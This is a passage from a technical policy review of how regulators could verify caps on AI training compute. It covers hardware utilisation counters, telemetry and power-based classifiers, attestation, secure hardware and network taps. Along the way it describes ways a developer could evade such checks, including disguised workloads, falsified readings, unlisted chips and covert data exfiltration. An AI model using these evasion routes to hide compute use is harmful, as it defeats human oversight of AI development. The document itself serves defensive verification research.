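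A developer could try to exploit this gap by multiplying matrices on the GPU's ordinary cores. On an H100, these have only about a fifteenth of the tensor cores' 16-bit speed, so training this way would be very inefficient. It would still matter under a strict cap, though. At peak speed, the ordinary cores of 10,000 H100s would take about 17 days to perform $10^{24}$ operations, the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban, and TFU would stay at zero.

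### Tests on single multiplications

Pedersen and colleagues first tested TFU on matrix multiplications. Multiplying an $M\times K$ matrix by a $K\times N$ matrix takes $2MNK$ operations, so they could calculate the true utilisation from the running time. They ran 500 multiplications of random sizes for each of seven combinations of chip and format, repeating each one for five minutes. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

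| Chip and format | TFU | TFU corrected for padding |
|---|---|---|
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| H100, 16-bit | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GB200, 4-bit | 1.21 | 1.15 |

These errors are small, although on the H100 in TF32 about one reading in seven was more than 5 points off. Correcting for padding nearly eliminated the error on the H100. It helped less on the GB200, where the corrected figures were consistently about 1 point too low.

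An inspector would find it hard to apply this correction to someone else's training run. Pedersen and colleagues ran each multiplication once under a profiler, a tool that counts the operations a routine executes. NVIDIA advises against leaving profilers on in production because they slow the work considerably. An inspector could instead calculate the padding from the matrix sizes, but those would reveal part of the model's design.

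### Comparison with 608 production jobs

Real training jobs gave much less consistent results. Pedersen and colleagues compared TFU with MFU for 608 jobs that an Nvidia research group ran over two weeks in 2025, each on between 8 and 5,888 H100 GPUs. The MFU figures came from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models.

The correlation between the two measures was 0.53, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in step. They differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and in about a fifth of jobs they differed by more than 10. Yet mean MFU across all jobs was 25.1% and mean TFU was 25.0%, because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. An inspector who compared only the cluster-wide averages would have missed these discrepancies.

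The table shows some of the groups by job size. The last column is the average gap divided by the group's average MFU, which is roughly the error the gap would cause in a compute total.

| GPUs per job | Jobs | Average MFU | Average gap (points) | Gap relative to MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 | 9% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 | 45% |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 | 45% |
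| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 | 12% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 | 11% |

Jobs on 768 or more GPUs had an average gap of about 2.4 percentage points, or 10% of their MFU. The gap varied little between jobs of the same size, so it was probably a steady bias in one or both measures, which more months of data wouldn't average out.

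Some of the larger gaps arose because Megatron-LM miscounted the operations in 82 jobs. Removing those jobs raised the correlation to 0.78, but 16.7% of the remaining jobs, or about 88, still had gaps of more than 10 points. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large gaps consistently came from wrong formulas rather than from TFU. Their conclusion is convincing for the cases they investigated, but they don't explain the others, which probably include most of the 16-GPU jobs.

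### The 288-GPU job

One job on 288 GPUs appeared to be among the most efficient in Nvidia's clusters. Megatron-LM reported an MFU of 54.27%, while the chip counters gave a TFU of 25.58%.

The job was training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, a design that sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. To save computation, this model compressed each token's data from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts. Megatron-LM's formula counted the experts' work as if they processed all 2,048. It also left out the compression and expansion steps, but these took much less computation than the formula overcounted, so the total was still about three times too high.

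With the correct formula, MFU was 18.45%. Over 30 days, the original figure would imply $4.0\times10^{23}$ operations and the corrected one $1.4\times10^{23}$. The error was unintentional. The researchers were using a new design that the formula didn't cover, and they had little reason to check an efficiency figure while working on the model's quality.

The counters weren't an exact measure of the operations the model needed either. TFU was still 39% higher than the corrected MFU. Pedersen and colleagues don't say whether the job repeated every forward pass to save memory. If it did, counting the repeats would raise the corrected MFU from 18.45% to 24.6%, and a normal amount of padding could account for the rest of the gap.

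The mistake also exposes a weakness in the comparison that Erben and colleagues recommend between hardware-based and design-based estimates of training compute. Multiplying software-reported MFU by the chips' peak speed and the running time gives the total number of tokens times the operations per token, which is the design-based estimate. For this job the two estimates would have matched exactly, and both would have been three times too high. The comparison is useful only if the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as the chip counters.

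Megatron-LM had a similar error for models that combine several types of layer. It counted every layer as the same standard type, and reported an MFU of 24.51% for a job with a TFU of 15.56%. After engineers corrected the formula, later runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs had an MFU of about 18% and a TFU less than 1 percentage point higher.

In another case the software figure was lower than the counter figure. A video-generating model on 256 GB200s had a reported MFU of 26% and a TFU of 34%. The software had left out recomputation, and including it raised the figure to 33%. By NVIDIA's own definition MFU should leave out recomputation, so the 26% was a correct MFU and the 33% was HFU, but Pedersen and colleagues present the omission as a miscount. Even the engineers who developed the metric seem to have mixed up the two, so a treaty would need to define its terms carefully.

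### A 6,144-GPU run and the fleet average

TFU performed best on a month-long training run with 6,144 GB200s, which consisted of 174 jobs and 711 hours of training. From moment to moment, the correlation between TFU and MFU was 0.72, but it rose to 0.98 when Pedersen and colleagues averaged each measure over a whole job. The two measures differed by less than 1 percentage point on average.

The results from the 174 jobs are strong evidence that TFU can track a large run, but all of those jobs were parts of the same run. The 608 jobs covered 80 different configurations, so they better indicate how TFU would perform on a model new to the inspector.

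In the same run, utilisation sometimes rose without a matching rise in output. Engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers to 16-bit only, to look for faults. The GPUs performed about as many operations per second as before, but their peak rate is lower with 16-bit numbers, so both MFU and TFU rose. A verifier would have been wrong to take this rise as a sign of more training.

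NVIDIA published broader measurements in December 2026, covering 54.8 million GPU-hours. General language-model training averaged 17.2% TFU, while the best-tuned runs reached 30–40%. That average is below the 20–60% that Erben and colleagues give as the usual range for MFU, even though TFU is normally higher than MFU.

Such a low average would complicate compute accounting. If a verifier assumed an MFU of 45% but the developer achieved 17.2%, the declared training would account for only 38% of the chip-hours it used. Baker and colleagues expected this problem for inefficient developers, but NVIDIA's figure suggests it would affect a lot of ordinary training.

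It also suggests that developers could often get much more computation from the chips they have. In one robotics run on 256 H100s, someone had left a debugging option on, and the GPUs spent most of each training step waiting for checks that ran on the CPUs. Switching it off raised TFU 2.5-fold. A forecast of that cluster's capacity based on its earlier readings would have been too low by the same factor.

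### The reported 11% at xAI

In spring 2026, several outlets reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was using only 11% of its GPUs. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* converted this into roughly 60,000 of 550,000 GPUs.

Stephanie Palazzolo's article for The Information, *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, originally reported that xAI, which had about 500,000 GPUs, had an MFU of around 11% in recent weeks. This is different from the share of GPUs in use. The figure came from a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* had already described the memo, in which xAI's president called the training performance of its compute "embarrassingly low", but gave no percentage. The 11% figure fits the memo's wording, but its only source is one unnamed person.

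An MFU of 11% could describe very different clusters:

| Situation | Share of chip-hours in use | MFU while in use |
|---|---|---|
| All chips training inefficiently | 100% | 11% |
| Half the chip-hours idle | 50% | 22% |
| Efficient training with long gaps | 27.5% | 40% |
| 89% of chip-hours idle | 11% | 100% |

The last row shows the popular interpretation, which is impossible in practice because the working chips would have to run at their full theoretical peak. In Nvidia's clock-sampling test, a GB200 that did nothing but multiply matrices had a TFU of about 55%.

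The first row is quite possible. If the tensor cores were active for 20% of cycles, the clock ran at 74% of its maximum and a quarter of the operations were recomputation, MFU would be 11% even if no chip ever stopped. xAI's chips were probably idle some of the time, since The Information explains that GPU use in training comes in bursts, with quieter periods while researchers study the results. But we can't tell how much from the 11% figure. It is also unclear whether the average included chips that were serving users or waiting for a job.

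The usual comparison with other companies is also unreliable. A researcher at a rival told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a summary on a personal website, turned this into a "typical" 40%. NVIDIA's average of 17.2% may be a fairer comparison. If the training behind that average repeated every forward pass, its MFU would have been no more than about 13%. So xAI's figure was low, but perhaps not far below normal.

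A large cluster can perform a great deal of computation even at low utilisation. If each GPU had the 16-bit peak speed of an H100, 500,000 GPUs running at an MFU of 11% would perform $1.4\times10^{26}$ operations in 30 days, 14 times the EU's threshold for a single model. They would take about seven months to reach the $10^{27}$ operations at which Miotti and Aguirre would ban a training run. At an MFU of 50%, which Mujtaba gives as xAI's target, they would take less than seven weeks.

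Another company may also be able to use the chips better. Tom's Hardware reports that Musk has handed xAI's Colossus 1 cluster, with more than 220,000 accelerators, to Anthropic, which uses it for inference. The publication says the cluster's mix of chip designs made it unsuitable for training xAI's own models. Low MFU at xAI was therefore a poor guide to how useful the cluster could be to another company.

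### Inflated usage figures

*xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* reports that some teams at xAI reran completed tests to improve their usage figures. *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy*, a Polish article from benchmark.pl, attributes the practice to "some researchers" without tying it to xAI, and says they feared losing their chips to another team. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because both articles are second-hand accounts of The Information's reporting and neither gives a name, a document or an estimate of how common the practice was.

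There is better evidence of similar behaviour with another measure, token use. Amazon began tracking how many tokens its employees used with AI tools and displaying the totals on internal leaderboards. Employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were automating unnecessary tasks to raise their totals, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Officially the totals didn't affect performance reviews, but one employee said managers looked at them anyway.

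Repeated tests look the same as new work in utilisation data, as do training steps repeated after a crash. Under a period cap, the tests would also use up part of the company's allowance, so its managers would want to stop them. A company near its cap could then have teams that exaggerate their use and managers who want the total to look smaller, and there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

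### How much error a cap would have to allow

In all of its tests, Nvidia was applying its own metric to its own staff's work to find waste, and no operator was trying to mislead anyone. A cap would therefore have to tolerate errors at least as large as those in the tests, even before allowing for cheating or tampering with the counters.

The margin of error to allow for software figures depends on whether someone has checked the formula. The 288-GPU job shows that an honestly reported figure for a new model design can be wrong by a factor of three. Nvidia's two formula errors made utilisation look too high, but a formula that omitted a type of layer would make it look too low. If nobody has checked the formula, a reported total would have to be below about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to show compliance with a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

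Counter figures can be much more accurate for large runs. The average gap for groups of jobs on at least 768 GPUs was between 2% and 12% of MFU, so an allowance of 15% seems reasonable if the verifier knows the number formats. That allowance is well within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows for compute estimates, whereas an unchecked software figure may fall far outside that margin. With a 15% allowance, a reported total below $8.7\times10^{24}$ would show compliance.

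Not knowing the number format would remove most of that advantage. If a verifier assumes 16-bit training on H100s but can't rule out 8-bit, the safe reported total falls to $4.3\times10^{24}$ operations. For GB200s, which can also work in 4-bit, it falls to $2.2\times10^{24}$. Recomputation can cause an error in the other direction, because counters include the repeated operations and can overstate the number required by a third.

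The allowance would have to be larger for smaller jobs. Among jobs on fewer than 768 GPUs, the average gap was about a quarter of MFU, even excluding the 288-GPU group. This matters mostly for period caps, which add up many small jobs.

Even a 15% allowance leaves many cases undecided. For the 10,000 H100s training in 16-bit under a cap of $10^{25}$, the limit was 39% utilisation, so a counter reading between about 34% and 45% could mean either compliance or a breach.

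## Recognising training from chip telemetry

A counter can show that a GPU's tensor cores were active 40% of the time without showing whether they were training a model or answering users' questions. The difference doesn't matter for a period cap, which counts both kinds of work. But an inspector enforcing a cap on training has to know what the chips were doing, preferably without relying on the operator's labels.

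Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to identify training from telemetry, the measurements a chip reports about itself. They used nine measurements that Nvidia's management software provides as standard: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link between the GPU and its server. Collecting them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the GPU. None of them contains code, model weights or training data.

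The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The runs were short, averaging less than three minutes each and taking about 65 hours of clock time in total.

### How the classifier works

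The classifier cuts each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and calculates 166 features for each, including averages, variation and how closely a reading repeats itself after a few seconds. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label, then classifies each window.

The researchers recommend a version with two stages. The first separates AI from other work, using all the features. The second separates training from inference, using patterns over time. It ignores absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed so that it doesn't simply learn how much power one model uses on one type of chip.

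Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training necessarily uses more energy than inference on the same tokens. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training takes about three times as many operations. If each operation uses the same energy, training also uses about three times as much energy. A developer can spread the extra energy use over a longer period, but can't avoid it without giving up the updates that train the model.

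This is of limited use to an inspector, who doesn't know how many tokens a job processed. Training on one million tokens would take about as much energy as running three million through the same model for users. Other simple measures have similar problems. Of the 286 non-training configurations the researchers tested on an H100, 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. The classifier therefore needs patterns over time.

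The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the windows that showed training (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training (its false-positive rate). The researchers never used windows from the same run for both fitting and testing. The classifier also transferred well to new hardware. When the researchers left out one GPU model at a time, accuracy on ordinary workloads from the missing model was always above 99%.

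Detection was weaker against some workloads that the researchers had deliberately disguised. (They introduce the 98.2% as a result for undisguised work, but it covers 1,396 runs and only 983 were undisguised, so it must include many of the others.)

### False alarms among thousands of jobs

Suppose an inspector takes one 30-second window from each of 10,000 jobs that aren't training. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 306 of them as training. If the cluster also ran 100 training jobs, the classifier would flag about 99 of those. About 24% of the 405 flagged jobs would be training.

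In the experiments, 97.4% of the classifier's alarms were correct, but more than half of the telemetry windows came from training. A much smaller share of its alarms would be correct on a cluster where training is rare. Alibaba's shared cluster ran about 14 million jobs in six months, and training made up about 7% of job executions. Classifying one window from each job there would produce more than 2,000 false alarms a day.

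Watching each job for longer doesn't necessarily help. A GPU produces 120 separate windows an hour, so it would average 3.7 false flags an hour. If one flag were enough to open an investigation, the inspector would soon be investigating nearly everyone. Requiring flags in most of a job's windows would clear honest jobs if the errors were scattered at random. But if the errors came from a few jobs that resemble training throughout, those jobs would still fail the test. The published rate is for windows rather than whole jobs, so we can't tell from it which would happen.

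The inspector could also change the detection threshold. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator might accept more false alarms in order to miss less training, while a cloud provider would probably prefer to bother fewer customers. Ignoring small jobs would also help. Even at peak 16-bit speed, a run needs 281,000 H100-hours to reach $10^{24}$ operations, the limit in MIRI's proposed ban, and very few jobs are close to that size.

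### Eight GPUs and honest readings

Each run in the experiments used at most eight GPUs in a single server, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain recognisable because GPUs that train a model together exchange data in a distinctive way. Their classifier detected at least 99.6% of multi-GPU training. However, none of the nine readings measures traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, so the pattern must have shown up indirectly, for example in power draw. A cluster of thousands of servers would add network delays and failures that were absent from the experiments. The experiments also didn't cover inference services with many simultaneous users, which would be among the most common sources of false alarms.

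Testing at a larger scale requires recordings from real clusters with trustworthy labels. Frontier developers have the clusters but probably wouldn't share the labels. One proposal is a public telemetry observatory, in which publicly funded clusters would publish labelled readings from their own AI work. Switzerland's Alps system is a natural candidate. It has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200s and was used to train Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are already public, so publishing its telemetry would reveal fewer secrets. The observatory could later add power probes and network measurements.

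A voluntary observatory for data-centre telemetry would be modelled on Galmon, a volunteer network that monitors Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. But Galileo broadcasts its signals to everyone, whereas a data centre has to choose to publish its telemetry. The observatory would therefore mostly attract operators that nobody is worried about, and a developer might offer its participation as a substitute for verification. It would still be useful for testing classifiers that recognise training from telemetry.

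The results also assume that the readings are genuine. This is reasonable for a cloud provider that monitors its customers, because a customer who rents a GPU doesn't normally control the system that collects the readings, but a developer that owns its cluster does. On one desktop computer, the researchers compared the GPU's reported power with a meter at the wall socket. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt that the GPU reported corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall. This suggests that unaltered readings are accurate, but it doesn't rule out a developer falsifying them.

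Rahman and Tajdari's method would need signed readings and secure firmware on owner-run clusters. According to Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman is also planning experiments with separate hardware sensors because software can falsify the readings used in the first study.

### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which the inspector trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it. The inspector sends the GPU a calculation, checks the answer and measures how long it took, without using the chip's own readings. If other work is competing for the same part of the chip, the answer arrives late.

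They designed four tests:

| Test | What the GPU has to do | What it competes for | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | search for an input that gives a rare output | ordinary cores and memory | T4 |
| Sequential delay | complete a long chain of steps, each needing the previous result | ordinary cores | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | multiply large matrices | tensor cores | H100 |
| Memory residency | process random data stored in the GPU's memory | memory | H100 |

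The matrix puzzle is the closest to AI work. Multiplying two matrices with 32,768 rows and columns takes $7.0\times10^{13}$ operations, or at least 71 milliseconds on an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If the GPU returns $C$ as the product of $A$ and $B$, the inspector can check it with less than a thousandth of the work by choosing a random vector $r$ and testing whether $Cr=A(Br)$.

Solving a hash puzzle depends on luck, so solution times vary widely. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the inspector would need about 100 puzzles to estimate the average time to within roughly 10%. Times on the sequential test vary much less.

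For the memory test, the inspector fills 60 GB of the GPU's memory with random data and later asks for a calculation that requires reading it. On an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the GPU, the memory couldn't hold both the model and the data, and the answer was noticeably late.

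The memory test uses little power because the inspector runs it only occasionally, but it occupies three quarters of an 80 GB H100's memory. That makes it impractical for a busy cluster. It might suit GPUs that an operator has declared idle, such as spares, although a small job could still fit in the remaining 20 GB. The other three tests use memory and power continuously and slow down legitimate work.

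None of the tests requires access to the operator's code or data, but they reveal much less than a classifier does. A late answer shows only that something else was using the chip. In the experiments that was always a language model running inference, but rendering a film could presumably cause a similar delay. An on-time answer is also limited evidence, because the method can identify the model of GPU that produced it but can't tell one H100 from another. Monfared and colleagues give no false-alarm or missed-detection rates and leave the choice of timing thresholds to future work, so the four tests are far from a usable inspection method.

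### Measuring current outside the chip

An inspector can avoid relying on a chip's software by measuring the electricity the chip draws. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 930 ordinary traces of five seconds each. The traces covered inference and three kinds of training on 17 language models, plus 25 other workloads.

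The classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on language models it hadn't encountered. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in the GPU's current during the optimiser update, when the software changes the model's weights. The current drops because the update is limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic.

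The probe took 10 million readings a second, but most of the useful information was in much slower changes. Accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings, which suggests that inspectors could use cheaper equipment.

The privacy risk may be greater than with telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design and weights of AI models from physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text from the way a mixture-of-experts model routed it. Recording less often might reduce the risk, but they didn't test this. Inspectors would also need physical access to the GPUs and probably a permanent presence on site.

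All of the inference in these tests was reading prompts (prefill), not generating new text (decode). Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings of prefill. One misclassified 2.4% of the windows as training, and the other misclassified all of them. The second had been trained on disguised as well as ordinary workloads, and the extra examples had made it more likely to mistake legitimate work for training.

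Kimpson therefore tests instead whether the current matches the work the operator declared. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on an H200 and fitted a model to examples of idling, prefill and decode, but not training. The model flagged at least 99.9% of training windows. When run continuously, it raised an alarm if it flagged three of five consecutive windows. On the test day, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

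One false alarm in 8.8 hours is good for one GPU, but at that rate a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. This rate is also uncertain, because the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours.

The monitor's reliability depends on the recordings used to set it up. Kimpson used one set to fit the model and another to set the alarm threshold. When he left idling out of both, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which an inspector would quickly notice. When he left idling and prefill out of the first set but kept idling in the second, the unfamiliar idle readings pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor on known training.

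An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. Non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. The monitor also flagged a run that did all the calculations of training but discarded every update, so no model learned anything.

### Training rhythms at the electricity meter

Putting a probe on every GPU would be expensive, and a single meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts continuously, but they conclude that a site of this size has no distinctive power signature that would identify it as AI.

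The timing of the load might be more revealing. Synchronous training alternates between calculation and data exchange about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulations to test a method that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

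At a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would set off the alarm about three times a day. Combining the results over a day reduced the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1%. But these results come from simulated power traces, and the researchers invented the model of inference because they had no measurements from a real site. Other regular loads, including large batches of inference, might also set off the alarm. The method needs a test on a real cluster before anyone relies on it.

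### Why a training label gives no total

Correct labels would fix one weakness of a utilisation figure, which can stay the same while the number of training GPUs doubles.

Labels can also lower the ceiling on training compute. A cluster of 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. If a classifier correctly finds that 2.5 million of them went to training, the training can't have used more than $8.9\times10^{24}$ operations at the 16-bit peak. The inspector can then conclude that the developer complied with a cap of $10^{25}$ for that month without knowing the cluster's utilisation. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, 2.5 million labelled hours would correspond to about 2.4 million hours of real training, because the false alarms would outnumber the misses.

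If the classifier labels 5 million hours as training, the ceiling rises to $1.78\times10^{25}$ operations and the inspector needs the utilisation figure again. The developer complied if utilisation was below 56%, and exceeded the cap if it was higher and all the hours went into one model. The label can't show whether they did, because a three-minute test on one GPU and a three-month run on 10,000 get the same label. It also doesn't give the number format or the share of operations that repeated earlier work.

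Power readings can't easily supply the missing total. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure total energy. Even a perfect energy meter would leave a wide range of possible totals. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy an A100 used per operation varied 25-fold across number formats and data, and twofold among 16-bit operations alone.

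They then calculated how much undeclared computing could go undetected by a power meter when the inspector also knows the declared number format. The answer was between 41% and 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in that format. The figure can exceed 100% because the undeclared work may use a faster format. The upper figure fell to 5.9% under a long list of extra conditions, including checks that nobody can yet carry out.

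Kimpson and colleagues studied single chips and gave no formula for a cluster. But if the same percentages held for 10,000 A100s over 30 days, 41% would be $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations, about three times the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban, and 5.9% would be $4.8\times10^{23}$. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a small prototype that combines power readings with live utilisation to estimate training operations directly. The Jetson is a miniature computer for robots and similar devices, so the approach would need much more development before it could work on a data centre.

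A classifier's categories may not match the legal ones. MIRI's draft treaty sets a lower limit for post-training than for training from scratch, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives both the same label. The EU's total also includes compute used to generate private training data with another model, but a classifier would correctly label that work as inference.

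## Proposals for readings an operator cannot alter

A current probe around a power cable gives a reading that the chip's owner can't edit in software. Most other figures from a cluster come from software the operator controls, so a verifier who accepts them is relying on the operator's honesty. These figures are declarations, and they become evidence when the verifier can check where they came from and whether anyone changed them.

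For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) wrote a monitoring program for AI servers, which they called "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the operator's hardware. They argue that a trustworthy version would have to prove that the monitor covers every connection and that nobody has tampered with the readings. The same two conditions apply to a utilisation figure, but most proposals for secure hardware deal mainly with tampering.

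### An attested reading, step by step

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from hardware about its identity, software or readings. Suppose a verifier wants to know how many operations each of 10,000 H100s performed in a month. An attested count would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip. A signature made with that key shows which chip produced the statement. If someone extracts the key, however, an ordinary computer can sign low readings while the real chip keeps working.
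2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. This prevents the operator from installing firmware that undercounts. It doesn't protect against bugs in the genuine firmware, or against a manufacturer that signs a dishonest version.
3. A protected counter adds up the operations, and the operator can't reset it. The verifier subtracts last month's reading from this month's. The result doesn't show which model the operations trained, or how many of them repeated earlier work.
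4. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number together with the reading. The operator therefore can't resend an old reading. The signature doesn't show where the chip is.
5. The verifier checks the replies against a list of all the chips. If a listed chip doesn't reply, the verifier has to confirm that it is broken or assume that it ran at full speed. A chip missing from the list never receives a challenge.

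A small gap in the list can make the other four steps ineffective. A training run might have signed counts that add up to $9.0\times10^{24}$ operations, under a cap of $10^{25}$. About 390 unlisted H100s running at peak for the month, or about 870 at 45% utilisation, could push the run over the cap even though every signature the verifier received was genuine.

Nvidia's H100 already has some of these parts. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it has keys fused into the chip at manufacture, checks its firmware at startup and can produce signed attestation reports. It also has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. The paper treats adapting them as the cheapest way to build a meter and the weakest against a determined cheat.

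The H100's attestation features are part of Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which protects a cloud customer's data from the owner of the machine. The taxonomy reports that GPU versions of this technology didn't yet support jobs on several GPUs, though Nvidia planned to add this. The limitation matters a great deal for proving what a large training job did, but probably less for a simple count, since each chip could sign its own reading and the verifier could add them up.

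### Meters in the chip or in a sealed box

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into AI hardware that report on its use or restrict it. The report came out of an August 2024 workshop with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Besides signed reports of compute, it covers encrypted connections between chips, which could show which chips are working together and limit how many can join. Verifying a cap on training runs requires knowing which chips contributed to the same model, and a separate counter on each chip can't show that.

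They also discuss offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The taxonomy describes one version that cuts a GPU's performance to 1% of normal when the licence expires. If a licence covered a fixed number of operations, the chip would itself enforce a period cap, and nobody would need to interpret a utilisation report.

One design spreads the meter and the off-switch over the whole chip. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a piece of essential circuitry and count down an allowance of authorised work. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. According to the taxonomy, 40,000 would probably not be enough once the designers add protection against attacks that read secrets from power use or disrupt the circuit with voltage spikes.

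*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes concentrating the security in one place. The paper is the first part of a three-part study for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a much smaller "guarantee processor" that monitors the instructions and data going in and out of the chip. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

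The guarantee processor could count operations without double-counting and sign statements about the training data or the model. The guarantees are called flexible because governments could update the rules the processor checks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the study, considers new chips, hardware added to existing ones, and changes to firmware or software alone. It also considers adapting the network controller that already connects a server to its neighbours.

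This is still only a design, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the modules conceptual. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. The guarantee processor would sit between a very fast chip and everything it communicates with, and the taxonomy reports finding no published answer to how much this would slow the chip.

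Baker and colleagues don't rely on any one device. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. They also expect that a cheat could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The layers that depend on people need less preparation, but their value is hard to predict. A whistleblower programme, for example, works only if someone who knows about the violation is willing to report it.

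### Recording network traffic

A network tap works independently of the AI chip, so operators could add taps to existing data centres. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya thinks the best place for them is the edge of the site, where relatively little data passes. He estimates that a group of 256 H100s serving a language model sends out about 0.77 gigabits a second. Most of this is formatting, since a single word of output can travel in a message of more than 200 characters. A site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits a second, which would fit on two modern 400-gigabit links.

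Cankaya estimates that the materials would cost $885,000 even if real traffic were 100 times heavier. That is about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1.

The tap would send the verifier a hash of the traffic, not the traffic itself. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but can't be turned back into the data. The operator would keep the original traffic and have to produce matching data on request.

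*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design in which neither side has to trust the other's tap completely. The verifier supplies the device that calculates the hashes, and a passive glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends out. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that no secrets are leaving with them.

The operator could also try to smuggle information out past the verifier, for example in the timing of messages or in unused header fields. To prevent this, the device would release messages on a fixed schedule and overwrite the unused fields with random numbers. To generate these, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

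The verifier can check a small random sample of the records. If a share $p$ of them is false, the chance that $k$ checks will find at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

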